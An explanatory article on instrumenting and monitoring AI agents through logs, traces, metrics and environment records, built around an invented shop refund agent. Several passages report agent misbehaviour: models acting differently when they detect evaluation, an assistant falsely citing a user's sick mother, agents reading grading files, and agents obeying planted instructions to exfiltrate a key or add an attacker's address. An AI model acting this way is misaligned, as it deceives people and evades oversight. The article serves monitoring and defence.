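# Instrumenting AI systems: measuring their behaviour and operating environment with quantitative metrics

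## What it means to instrument an AI system

Instrumenting an AI system means adding tools that record its behaviour and operating conditions so that people can quantify both. The practice comes from software engineering, where programs have long logged their errors, delays and workload. Engineers can usually predict what a conventional program will do with a given input by reading its code. Nobody can do this with a large language model, which may also respond differently to the same input twice. Much of what people know about such a system's behaviour therefore comes from recording and measuring it.

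Many of these systems are agents. An agent is an AI model that works on a task over several steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a database search or a payment service. The model itself only produces text. Software called the harness or scaffold gives the model its instructions, tools and memory, and carries out the actions specified in that text. The harness is part of the operating environment, which includes everything outside the model that can affect its behaviour, including tools, permissions, network, hardware, users and other agents.

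This section illustrates its definitions with an invented refund agent that answers an online shop's customers. The agent handles 100,000 conversations a month and can look up an order, read the shop's refund policy, issue a refund or pass the customer to a member of staff. Companies have already had trouble with simpler systems. Fortune reported that Air Canada's chatbot told customers about a refund policy that did not exist. An agent with the same fault and a payment tool could also pay out the refunds.

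### Logs, traces and metrics

The refund agent's instrumentation consists of the parts, in it or around it, whose purpose is to record data. Telemetry is the stream of records those parts send out while the agent runs. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that supplies common formats for such records, divides telemetry into logs, traces and metrics.

A log is a time-stamped record of an event, such as the refund tool returning an error at 14:03:22. Log lines usually lack context, such as which customer's request led to the error. Spans supply that context by recording individual timed steps, such as a model call or a tool call, along with details like the order number. A trace links all the spans from one request under a root span, which covers the request from start to finish.

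Suppose a customer asks for a £40 refund on a kettle. The root span for the request lasts 9.0 seconds. Its child spans are a model call that selects the order lookup (2.5 seconds), the lookup (0.3), a second model call that checks the order against the policy (3.1), a call to the refund tool (0.8) and a last model call that writes the reply (2.1). The harness's own work takes the remaining 0.2 seconds.

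A metric is a number that a fixed rule computes from the records, and the rule has to specify in advance details such as whether to count calls or customers. Suppose the agent sets out to pay 8,000 refunds in a month and the refund tool fails on 120 first attempts. If the harness retries each failed call once and every retry succeeds, the failure rate is 1.5 per cent of calls (120 of 8,120), while the share of customers left without their refund is zero. Both figures are correct. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a web shop that has perfect uptime but is still unreliable, because it does not always put the black shoes in the basket when a user clicks on them.

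Agents need fuller records than most software. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) says that conventional logs have no place for things such as exchanges with the model, tool use and messages between agents. OpenTelemetry now has conventions for some of this. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) explains that each agent run, model call and tool call becomes a span, while duration and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) become metrics. In the system that paper describes, engineers could trace a wrong answer to the step at fault, whether a model's response, a tool's result or the choice of agent. The agents kept separate logs, though, so following a request from one agent to another meant joining the logs afterwards.

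Outputs alone can mislead about where a fault lies. Suppose the refund agent pays for a purchase that is far too old. The model may have ignored the policy, or the harness may have dropped the policy text to make room in a long conversation. The customer would see the same reply either way. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a research tool that guards against this confusion by saving the complete context that the harness assembles before every model call, along with each tool definition, each change to the agent's memory and each altered file. It also records the model name the researcher requested and the name the provider reports, since the model behind a name may change. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and partner organisations, separates questions about the AI system from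 questions about its environment. It advises dealing with the environment first when testing capabilities, because a missing tool or an unclear instruction can look like a failing of the model.

### Evaluation, monitoring, observability and runtime assurance

In everyday use, instrumentation overlaps with several related terms, including evaluation. Evaluation before release puts a system through chosen tests in a controlled setting. This also requires instruments, and evaluators have written much of the recent work on agent records. For example, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) divides the record of a test run into inputs, execution and outputs, and marks whether the model, the scaffold or the benchmark (the standard set of test tasks) produced each item. The same instruments can keep running after release, when the system handles customers' requests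 instead of test cases.

In this section, monitoring means reading a system's records, or having a program read them, and comparing what they show with what was expected. A company that keeps complete traces of every conversation but never examines them is not monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the term more broadly, for any type of measurement after release, including data collection. An earlier NIST playbook, *Measure*, separates record-keeping from monitoring. It advises organisations to instrument a system by maintaining histories and audit logs that people can review for sources of error, and it covers the monitoring of behaviour in production under a different heading.

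OpenTelemetry defines observability as the ability to understand a system's internal state by examining its outputs. A system can be more or less observable. An engineer can tell from the refund agent's traces that a slow reply came from a slow order database. The same traces may not show why the model judged a six-week-old purchase refundable, which is one reason to also use instruments that measure the model's internal computations.

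Runtime assurance goes further than any of these because it acts on the system. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" around an autonomous system that can intervene and steer it to a safe condition. For the refund agent, the wrapper could be a few lines of ordinary code that block any refund above £200 or for a purchase older than 30 days. The drawbacks listed in the guidebook include added complexity, computing overhead, further testing of the wrapper and the difficulty of defining the boundary of safe behaviour. The refund agent shows this last difficulty, since "damaged on arrival" is much harder to write as code than a date limit.

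A wrapper also changes what the records show about the model. Once the wrapper blocks every refund past the deadline, the number of late refunds paid falls to zero, however often the model tries to pay one. To measure the model's behaviour, a shop has to record attempts and blocks separately from payments.

### From a claim back to an instrument

Recording everything the refund agent does would be expensive, and would still leave out whatever nobody thought to record. Tate (2019) describes one way to choose what to record in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, a briefing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government. The briefing covers the testing and evaluation of military systems that perceive, plan and choose for themselves. Tate starts with the assurance case, a structured argument that a system is dependable enough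 to field in a specific setting, and works backwards to the arguments that would make the case convincing, the evidence those arguments need, the measurements that would provide the evidence and, last, the instrumentation that would take the measurements. Every step is needed because, as Tate writes, "A pile of evidence is not an argument," and an argument needs evidence to be convincing.

The claim that the refund agent rarely pays refunds that policy forbids is about what the system will not do, whereas testing, as Tate observed, has historically concentrated on what a system can do. One successful payment shows that the agent can issue refunds, but no single conversation shows that it will never issue a forbidden one.

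To test whether the agent "rarely" grants forbidden refunds, the shop needs to express "rarely" as a rate and choose a denominator. Suppose that in one month the agent pays 8,000 refunds, and that 2,000 customers ask for a refund the policy forbids, of whom 40 get it. Those 40 make up 0.04 per cent of conversations, 0.5 per cent of refunds paid and 2 per cent of forbidden requests. If more customers with valid claims wrote in, the first two percentages would fall even though the agent had become no stricter, but the third would not. The shop might therefore settle on the claim that in any month the agent grants fewer than 1 in 100 forbidden requests, which is false here because the agent granted 2 in 100.

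The argument for such a claim would be roughly that all refunds pass through one tool and the shop checks every request against the policy, so the number of forbidden payments divided by the number of forbidden requests gives the rate. These premises can fail if, for example, the agent gives out store credit through a different tool, or passes a customer to a member of staff with a misleading summary and that person then pays.

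The evidence for the argument would be a month's count of forbidden requests and forbidden payments, and a comparison of the refund tool's records with the shop's payment ledger to find payments that left no span. Customer satisfaction scores would be the wrong evidence, because customers who get refunds against the rules have good reason to be pleased.

To produce the tally, the shop needs a rule for deciding whether policy forbade a given refund. The shop can decide many cases automatically from dates and amounts. When the answer depends on whether the item arrived broken, a person or a grader (a classifier or language model that labels records) has to judge. Ensuring that the label captures what the shop means by "forbidden" is a separate problem.

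The shop can now list the instruments it needs. It needs a span for every refund call, with the order number, the amount and the stated reason. It needs the conversations, including those in which the agent refused, so that it can count forbidden requests. It also needs the purchase date as the agent saw it and the version of the policy that the harness supplied. The policy version is easy to forget. Suppose the shop cuts its refund window from 30 days to 14 on the tenth of the month, but some servers keep supplying the old text until the twelfth. If the agent refunds a 20-day-old purchase on the eleventh, the mistake could be the model's or the harness's, and nobody can tell which without the policy version. A team that had started with the records its software already produced, typically response times and token counts, would have discovered the gap only when someone asked about a refund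 like this one.

Tate presented the chain as a framework and did not test it against other ways of planning measurement. It also predates today's language-model agents. It is useful in practice because it reveals missing records before anyone needs them.

### Why tests before release are not enough

The shop probably can't gather all its evidence in advance. Exhaustive testing is one traditional basis for assurance, but Tate argued that autonomous systems can meet too many different situations to be tested this way. Even if customers could send the refund agent only five kinds of message, a ten-turn conversation would have 5^10, or about 9.8 million, possible sequences. The agent's real traffic would take more than eight years to supply that many conversations. Testing a well-chosen selection helps less than it would with simpler equipment because, as Tate also warned, behaviour may not change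 smoothly between the tested points. For example, an agent that refuses refunds at day 31 and day 45 may still pay one at day 38 to a customer who mentions a bereavement.

A test can also miss a fault simply because the fault is rare. If a system makes 40 wrongful payments in a month of 100,000 conversations, a test on 500 conversations drawn at random from that traffic has about an 82 per cent chance of containing none (0.9996 to the power of 500), so the system could pass.

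Tests also do not reproduce the conditions of use. Rao and colleagues point out that evaluators mostly work in controlled settings, which lack the variety of real interactions, and that a model's outputs can differ between runs on the same input. They add that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently once released. The clue that reveals a test can be trivial. Dubois and colleagues report that error messages in AgentHarm, a set of tests for harmful behaviour by agents, showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark", which researchers noticed only later.

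AI systems also meet users their testers did not anticipate. In *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026), Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, set six personal-assistant agents to recover £350 for a train ticket after the 28-day claim window had closed. Simulated recipients answered their emails. One assistant, running on the model Grok 4.7, sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 115 of them to companies, ombudsmen and consumer groups. Another, on Fable 5.1, told five organisations about the illness of the user's mother and falsely gave it as the reason for the late request. One staged dispute with six agents is weak evidence of how often this happens in real correspondence. But such assistants are now part of the environment a refund agent works in, and an agent tested with only human customers in mind would not have met this behaviour in testing.

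Tests before release have an advantage over live records because the tester knows the right answer and can stage a dangerous case without anybody losing money. NIST's playbook therefore advises organisations to collect the same metrics in testing and in use, document how the two settings differ, and track where the metrics diverge. If the refund agent grants 0.5 per cent of forbidden requests in testing and 2 per cent in its first month of service, the gap is itself a finding, and the environment records are the place to look for its cause.

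### How settled the practice is

The most complete survey of measurement after release is NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026 by Rao and colleagues, most of whom worked at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 specialists from federal agencies, one with 26 invited experts from universities, civil society and industry, and one with 157 people at a meeting of NIST's AI consortium. About 200 outside experts took part. The team also read 87 papers that either described monitoring in real use or advanced the methods for it. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team then sorted excerpts from the papers into the same categories.

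This produced six categories of monitoring. The table gives each category's defining question, slightly shortened, and an invented example of a metric for the refund agent.

| Category | Defining question | A metric for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of forbidden refund requests granted |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Share of refund calls that time out |
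| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and of high quality? | Share of refused customers who write again to ask why |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Share of planted instructions in customers' messages that the agent obeys |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to regulations and directives? | Share of legally required refunds paid on time |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Difference in wrongful refusals between groups of customers |

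The categories overlap, and they received uneven attention. Operational and compliance monitoring drew a smaller share of the comments and excerpts. Human factors came up more among workshop participants than in the papers, which gave more space to security.

The report found that best practices, validated methods and common terminology for monitoring deployed AI are still at an early stage, although everyone consulted agreed on the need for them. Participants described a lack of trusted standards, too few reliable sets of correct answers to check outputs against, and logs scattered across separate parts of the infrastructure. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one said. These are practitioners' opinions, which the organisers recorded only in notes, and the literature search stopped at June 2025. The report is good evidence of what people in the field find hard, but it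 did not measure how well any monitoring method works.

The term "log" has no single agreed meaning. OpenTelemetry defines a log as a single time-stamped message. Dubois and colleagues (April 2026) use the word for any record generated by the use of an AI system, including prompts, reasoning text, tool outputs and test scores. Two teams could therefore each promise an auditor "complete logs" and hand over very different records.

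## Recording what a system does in logs and traces

Engineers decide what a log can contain when they build the recorder, often before anyone knows which questions the log will be used to answer. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, published in November 2026, reviews 90 studies and divides these decisions into where to log, what to log and how to log. Only 16 of the studies deal mainly with making records, while the others organise or analyse them. The survey's account of logging is therefore based on a small set of research systems, and companies may log differently.

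### Where and what to log

Logging can happen at three levels. Execution-level logging follows a whole run and links its steps. Invocation-level logging records single calls to a model or tool. Communication-level logging records what passes between agents, or between an agent and another component, and who handed the work to whom. For the refund agent, these levels cover the customer's whole conversation, the call that pays the £40, and the hand-over to a member of staff.

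The survey sorts what records contain into five kinds: execution context (which agent was acting and in what state), inputs and results, runtime metadata such as durations and token counts, any reasoning the system exposes, and permissions. Most systems record the first three, which software can copy as it runs. Fewer record reasoning or permissions, because some part of the system must first expose them or attach them to the action. Without permissions, a log might show that the refund agent paid £250 but not whether a manager had lifted its £200 limit.

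### Hooks inside the harness

Most of the surveyed systems log through code hooked into the harness. When the model requests a tool, this code records the time, the tool's name and its arguments, lets the tool run, then records the result. Because the code runs where the harness assembles the prompt, it can also record the customer's message and the policy text the model received. It misses any action that bypasses the hooks, such as a call to a new tool that nobody has wrapped. It is also specific to one harness, so an engineer who changes the harness may have to rewrite it.

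TRACE, the auditing framework from *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, works this way, through an extension that is not exposed to the agent. Its first experiment shows why a log needs the full context. Six models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections in 3,000 trials. Every model received the same ten search results for each question, but the harness varied a short "memory" about the user. A memory that the user liked a publisher raised the share of answers citing that publisher among the first three sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. A memory that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the election's integrity raised citations of an article containing a false claim or conspiracy theory by 6.3 points. That increase came mostly from Claude Opus 5.5, which went from 24 to 54 per cent, while the three OpenAI models never cited such an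 article. A memory about a houseplant had no detectable effect.

The harness delivered each memory as a hidden message just before the question, so a log of only the question, the searches and the answer would have omitted the one thing that differed between conditions. The percentages apply to a deliberately minimal research harness, and commercial assistants may handle memories differently.

### Observers outside the harness

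The alternative is to intercept actions at a boundary they have to cross. A gateway in front of the shop's payment service can record every refund request, including one from a script the harness has no record of. A network monitor can log which servers the agent's machine contacts, though encryption usually hides what it sends them. A recorder at the operating-system boundary can capture system calls, which are the requests a program makes to open a file, start another program or connect to a server.

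These observers lack the harness's context. A system call may show that a process connected to the payment server at 14:03:22, but not which customer had asked for a refund or which policy the model had read. The survey found only a few systems that combine both kinds of record.

In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) ran an agent in a small virtual machine and recorded the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every program it started. To keep the log manageable, they left out frequent calls that name no file, host or program. In one run, the agent's own log contained a single action, which was a piece of code that looked up seven article titles. The system record showed that this code had connected to the Crossref database 35 times. They also built a malicious example in which the agent's log shows that a helper script finished successfully, while the system calls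 show that the script opened a private key and sent it to an outside server.

The record of an action should therefore carry more weight than the agent's own account when the two disagree. The refund agent's model could write "I have refunded £40" even after the payment failed, whereas the payment service creates its record as it handles the request. That record may contain errors, and the shop needs separate proof that nobody has altered it, but it does not depend on the model's description. The message is still the best evidence of what the shop told the customer, which matters because a company can be held liable for what its chatbot says, as Air Canada was.

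### What AgentSpy found

Bühler and colleagues tested three models on 77 tasks, three times each, using OpenAI's Codex as the harness. They examined the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed the task's tests. In 16 of them (18 per cent), the agent did something unrelated to the task, such as searching the web unasked or exploring directories. In 15 (17 per cent), it reached the result without some or all of the guidance that developers supplied. In six (7 per cent), all with a DeepSeek model, it read the files used for grading.

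Two of the paper's authors made these judgements and agreed on almost all of them. They flagged a combination if any of its three runs showed the behaviour, so the percentages are shares of combinations, not of runs. Calling a web search "unrelated" is also partly a matter of opinion. Even so, test scores alone would have shown nothing unusual in any of the 88 cases.

The same records can show how consistently an agent works. AgentSpy reduces each run to the commands it ran, the files it used and the hosts it contacted, and turns the counts within each type into proportions. For each type, the similarity of runs *a* and *b* is the sum of the smaller proportions divided by the sum of the larger ones:

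sim(a, b) = Σ min(pₐ, p_b) / Σ max(pₐ, p_b)

Suppose one run makes five-sixths of its connections to host X and one-sixth to host Y, while another splits them equally. The smaller proportions for each host add up to 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 and the larger to 5/6 + 1/2 = 4/3, so the similarity is the ratio of the two, 0.5. AgentSpy averages this figure over the three types. In 92.2 per cent of comparisons, sets of runs of one task scored higher than sets that mixed in another task. The measure does not account for volume, so a run that made ten times as many connections in the same proportions would still score 1.

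The researchers also planted malicious instructions in the guidance files and applied fixed rules to the system calls. The agent carried out the planted behaviour in 18 of 25 runs, and the rules caught 14 of them. The rules raised no alarm in the 32 runs without malicious behaviour, although that could still happen fairly easily with a false-alarm rate of several per cent. All four misses involved the same attack, which added an attacker's address to the settings of a code repository. No rule applied because the change was inside the folder where the agent was allowed to write. Recording at the boundary can capture such a change, but someone still has to write a rule that flags it as harmful.

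### One refund as a trace

The £40 kettle refund introduced earlier took 9.0 seconds. The table gives its spans in more detail and adds one from the shop's payment service. All the figures are invented.

| Span | Parent | Operation | Duration | Recorded details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | Whole request | 9.0 s | Conversation 5521, agent version 3.2 |
| B | A | Model call | 2.5 s | 1,850 tokens in, 60 out; requests order lookup |
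| C | A | Order lookup | 0.3 s | Argument: order 7731. Result: kettle, £40, bought 12 days ago |
| D | A | Model call | 3.1 s | 2,300 tokens in, 90 out; requests refund |
| E | A | Refund tool | 0.8 s | Arguments: order 7731, £40. Result: paid |
| F | E | Payment service | 0.6 s | £40 paid, ledger entry 90417 |
| G | A | Model call | 2.1 s | 2,450 tokens in, 120 out; writes reply |

All seven spans carry the same trace identifier. Each also has its own identifier and, except for the root, its parent's, so software can rebuild the tree. A parent link shows which operation started another, but not whether the model paid because it had read the policy correctly.

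Span F comes from a different program, probably on a different machine. It joins the trace only if the refund tool sends the trace identifier and span E's identifier with its request, usually in a header, and the payment service copies them into its own record. Engineers call this trace propagation. If the payment service ignores the header, F starts a separate trace, and the shop has to match the two traces by order number, amount and time. Matching on amount and time alone could fail if two customers received £40 in the same second, or if the machines' clocks were out of sync.

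Such gaps are common. The survey found that systems record local activity more consistently than exchanges between agents or components, and that recording both ends of an exchange is enough only if the records also show who was dealing with whom. The ledger comparison described earlier measures the shop's gap. If 7,920 of the agent's 8,000 payments have a matching refund span, 99 per cent are linked and someone should investigate the other 80.

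Engineers can use existing software to do some of this recording. *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that attaches recorders to nine harnesses and translates their different kinds of model call and tool call into a common set of spans.

### Four metrics from the trace

Model calls took (2.5 + 3.1 + 2.1) / 9.0, or 86 per cent, of the total time. Speeding up the order database would therefore barely shorten the customer's wait. Such sums can count nested spans twice. Adding every duration below the root gives 9.4 seconds, more than the whole request took, because F ran during E.

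We can calculate the cost of a conversation from its token counts. The three model calls used 6,600 input tokens and 270 output tokens. Input grows with each call because the harness resends the conversation so far. At invented prices of £2 per million input tokens and £10 per million output tokens, handling this refund cost 1.32p + 0.27p = 1.59p, and 100,000 similar conversations would cost £1,590.

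The tool failure rate is the number of tool spans that ended in an error divided by all tool spans. Here that is 0 out of 2, which means little until the shop adds up a month of traces.

The late-refund rate is the share of paid refunds that were for purchases older than the policy allows. The order lookup returned a purchase age of 12 days, so this refund is within a 14-day limit. Unlike the other three metrics, this rate depends on the content of a tool's result.

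Such metrics can distinguish systems with similar outcomes. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in nine harnesses, average correctness over 23 benchmarks ranged from about 0.42 to 0.77. Several measures of planning, tool use and efficiency varied even more.

### Shared names for AI records

Programs can compute these metrics across different systems only if the systems label their data the same way. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines such labels, called attributes. For model call B, `gen_ai.operation.name` would be `chat`, `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` would be 1,850 and `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` would be 60. `gen_ai.request.model` holds the name of the model the harness requested, and `gen_ai.response.model` holds the name of the model that produced the response. For refund call E, the operation would be `execute_tool`,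 with the tool's name in `gen_ai.tool.name` and any failure in `error.type`. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers root span A, whose operation would be `invoke_agent` and whose attributes would include `gen_ai.agent.version` and `gen_ai.conversation.id`.

A trace can follow these conventions and still lack useful data. The only attributes they require for every model call are the operation and the provider's name. They recommend token counts but don't require them, so a compliant trace may lack the data needed to calculate the cost metric. The shop would also have to add its own attribute to record the version of its refund policy.

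The rule for content is stricter. The attributes `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages`, `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` and `gen_ai.tool.call.result` are all "Opt-In", so a recorder leaves them out unless someone turns them on. OpenTelemetry explains that instructions and messages are often large and sensitive, and that storing them may be expensive or raise regulatory problems. With the default settings, the kettle trace would keep its durations, token counts and errors but lose the order number and purchase date from the tool spans, so the shop could not calculate its late-refund rate from such traces. For live systems with sensitive or bulky data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it on the span.

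OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* lists the conventions' status as "Development", meaning they are unfinished. It specifies that existing recorders should keep using the older version by default, unless a user sets the variable `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` to `gen_ai_latest_experimental`. Two parts of one shop's system might therefore use different names for the same quantity, and a dashboard that queried only one name would omit data recorded under the other without warning.

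OpenTelemetry has since moved the conventions to a separate repository, as its *Moved* notice confirms, and the names given here date from before the move. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a blog post from the software company TrueFoundry, dates the move to June 2026. It reports that the new repository still marked the conventions as "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August.

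Suppliers are adding OpenTelemetry support. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that Anthropic began a public beta of trace export in October 2026. The beta covers its Messages API (which programs use to call Claude), its Managed Agents service and its software development kits. A shop using Claude could collect traces from these, but would still have to instrument its own payment service.

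### Keeping a sample without distorting the rates

Many companies do not keep every trace. A shop might keep all failed traces, because engineers want to study them, and a random 1 per cent of the others. If 500 of a month's 100,000 traces end in an error, the shop keeps those 500 and 995 of the 99,500 successful ones. Failures then make up 33 per cent of the stored traces, although the true failure rate is 0.5 per cent.

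The correction is to weight each stored trace by one divided by its probability of being kept. A failed trace has a weight of 1 and a successful one a weight of 1/0.01 = 100, since it stands for itself and 99 discarded traces. The estimated failure rate is therefore:

(500 × 1) / (500 × 1 + 995 × 100) = 500 / 100,000 = 0.5 per cent

The same weights work for other metrics. If failed requests take 20 seconds on average and successful ones take 9, the unweighted average over the stored traces is 12.7 seconds, while the weighted average is 9.1. In general, if trace *i* has the value yᵢ and was kept with probability πᵢ, the estimated average is Σ(yᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ(1/πᵢ).

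This works only if the shop stores the probability with each trace. If an engineer raised the share of successful traces kept from 1 to 5 per cent, failures would fall from 33 to 9 per cent of stored traces over a similar month, even if the agent hadn't changed.

Rare behaviour that causes no error is harder to capture. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) warns that checks designed for conventional logs can miss failures specific to agents, and that an agent may finish a task without having done it properly. When an agent pays a forbidden refund, for example, the payment goes through normally and the trace counts as successful. If the agent pays 40 such refunds in a month and the shop keeps 1 per cent of successful traces, there is a 67 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 40) that it keeps none of the 40. If it keeps one, that trace is given a weight of 100, so the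 estimate is 100 refunds. The estimates would average 40 over many such months, but no single month's estimate could be 40, because each is a multiple of 100.

The shop would do better to keep every trace that includes a refund payment, about 8,000 a month, and sample the rest. It cannot make this choice when a conversation begins, because it doesn't yet know whether the agent will pay a refund. OpenTelemetry lists attributes that should be available at the start of a model span because they may matter for sampling, such as the operation, the provider and the requested model, but none of them shows whether a refund will follow. The recorder therefore has to hold the spans until the trace ends and then keep or discard them together. Otherwise, the store will fill up with incomplete traces.

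### What recording costs

Storing the text of short conversations takes little space. The kettle trace contains 6,870 tokens of input and output, or about 27 kilobytes at roughly four characters a token, so 100,000 similar conversations would take 2.7 gigabytes. Long tasks can take far more space because the harness resends the conversation with each model call. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls, starting with 1,850 input tokens and adding 500 each time. A logger that saves every input in full will store 2.66 million tokens, or more than 10 megabytes, for one task. The last input contains 51,350 tokens, including everything from the earlier ones. Saving each message once, along with a list of the messages included in each call, would cut storage about fiftyfold, and the lists would still show when the harness had dropped the policy text.

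Recording also takes time. If the harness waits for each record to upload, a slow log server delays the reply to the customer. Uploading in the background avoids the delay, but a crash may then destroy the most recent records, which are often the ones engineers need most.

Bühler and colleagues tested how much their monitoring slowed agents down by running each of 12 tasks ten times with monitoring and ten times without. They found no statistically significant difference for any task, but ten runs per condition were too few to show that the slowdown is negligible. Running times varied so much that the monitored runs had the shorter median for eight of the tasks, although monitoring cannot speed an agent up. For another task, the monitored median was about a third longer (141 seconds against 107), and even this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers calculated that detecting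 differences of the sizes they observed would take between 30 and 18,200 runs per condition.

A team could measure the effect of recording more clearly by replaying the same stored model responses with recording on and off, since most of the variation comes from the model. TRACE already lets researchers replace the model with predetermined responses.

### When detailed and uniform records are not enough

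The survey concludes that even detailed logs may not be sufficient evidence, because what counts as sufficient depends on the question. The kettle trace is enough to explain why the reply took nine seconds, but if the customer's right to a refund depended on whether the kettle arrived broken, the trace could not settle it, because it contains only the customer's claim. Later analysis cannot accurately restore what the recorder left out. Some tools try to fill the gap by reconstructing an agent's reasoning from its inputs and outputs, and the survey recommends keeping these inferences separate from the recorded data.

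The survey suggests withholding one type of record at a time to find out which types matter. The shop could give reviewers the same refund traces with and without the policy version and count how many verdicts change. If none do, the shop may not need that field for this question. The survey proposes this method for future research and reports no results from it.

Traces in the same format can also record different things. Suppose the shop buys a second refund agent, and both agents produce valid `execute_tool` spans. The first agent's harness opens a new span for every attempt, while the second's opens one span per refund and retries inside it. With the retries from the earlier example, the first agent's spans would give a failure rate of 1.5 per cent and the second's would give zero. The survey proposes that frameworks explicitly agree on what terms such as "invocation" and "delegation"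 mean. Until they do, the shop can run the same scripted refund, with one deliberate failure, through both harnesses and check how each records it before comparing failure rates.

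## Measuring the environment a system runs in

Two harnesses can report different failure rates for the same refund, but test conditions can also change what an agent actually does. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tested two models on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks drawn from real software projects. It also ran the test with restricted internet access and with the projects' version histories sealed, so that agents could not look up the finished fixes there. Under these restrictions, the score of Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent, widening the gap between them from 12.4 to 19.0 points. Because Cursor made both changes together, these scores do not show how much each one contributed.

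If a shop finds that its refund agent grants 2 per cent of forbidden requests, that figure holds only for the conditions in which the shop measured it. Without a record of those conditions, nobody can tell whether the figure still applies after the tools change, or compare it fairly with another shop's.

### Six layers to record

At least six layers of the environment can affect the refund agent. For each layer, the table gives an invented example of what the shop's documents might state and a measurement that could contradict it.

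| Layer | Declared condition | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Version 3.2, with the 14-day refund policy | Hash of the harness code, and of the policy text in each prompt |
| Tools and permissions | Refunds of up to £200 | Tools offered in each model call; result of a £201 test refund on a dummy order |
| Network reach | Order database and payment service only | Result of trying to connect to a server that is not on the list |
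| Computing resources | 4 GB of memory, 10 seconds per tool call | Limits actually enforced, peak memory, number of timeouts and killed processes |
| Users | Customers writing in English | Share of conversations in each language, and share sent by software |
| Other agents | None | Number of messages and files from other agents in each prompt |

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a text or file. If one word of the policy changes, the hash changes too, so the shop can compare 100,000 prompts without reading them. The table leaves out the model because it is not part of the environment. Checking which model a provider is actually serving is a separate problem.

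The user layer is difficult to measure because users aren't labelled in advance. One approach is to classify their sessions afterwards. Anthropic classified about 400,000 sessions of its coding tool Claude Code, from about 235,000 people, by the kind of work, who was doing it and whether it succeeded. These labels are estimates, whereas an engineer can read a memory limit directly from the machine.

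### Declared and measured conditions

A system's declared environment is the conditions given in a document, settings file or prompt, and its measured environment is the conditions that instruments detect when it runs. Both belong in the records, but logging software often copies the declared value and records it as a measurement. For example, "network access: none" in a trace may show only that someone entered that value in a settings file.

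The mismatch between the declared environment and the measured one can be a metric. Suppose a shop cuts its refund window to 14 days, but 1,200 of the month's 100,000 prompts still contain the old 30-day text. The measured policy then differs from the declared policy in 1.2 per cent of conversations.

### The operational design domain

Engineers of automated vehicles call the conditions a system is built for its operational design domain (ODD). These conditions can concern the road, the weather or the vehicle, and *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) gives examples such as road type, visibility, speed limits and minimum tyre pressure. NIST has proposed an "operating envelope specification", a structured description of the driving environment that software can use in calculations, including while the vehicle is moving.

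Regulators now use the idea too. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft rules emphasised defining the ODD and required manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report safety-relevant events (the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

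*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines ODD monitoring as checking whether current conditions, as measured by the vehicle's sensors, satisfy the written specification. It adds that methods for measuring these conditions remain largely unstandardised.

A hypothetical shuttle bus has an ODD that requires visibility of at least 100 metres and no snow. Once a second, a monitor checks both conditions and counts that second as inside the ODD only if both hold. The shuttle drives for 200 hours in a month. Visibility is too low for 3,600 seconds and it snows for 2,700, with 900 seconds of overlap. The shuttle is therefore outside its ODD for 3,600 + 2,700 − 900 = 5,400 seconds, or 1.5 hours, which is 0.75 per cent of its driving time.

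The monitor also lets engineers split other metrics by condition. If the shuttle brakes hard 24 times that month, the overall rate is 0.12 an hour. If 4 of those events fall in the 1.5 hours outside the ODD, the rate is 2.7 an hour outside and 0.10 inside. The overall rate doesn't show this roughly 26-fold difference, though four events are too few to estimate it precisely. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting* warns that safety indicators are only meaningful if they account for the conditions that affect exposure to risk.

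Measuring time outside the operational design domain depends on the monitor detecting each exit. *Operational Design Domain Metrics (Metrics Episode 11)* (2020) therefore also recommends measuring the fraction of violations that the vehicle detects. If a review of the shuttle's video found another half-hour of snow that its sensors had missed, the monitor would have detected 1.5 of 2 hours, or 75 per cent. The post suggests finding missed violations by investigating the causes of failures and incidents. This is practical, but it does not find those that caused no trouble, so it will not give the true fraction.

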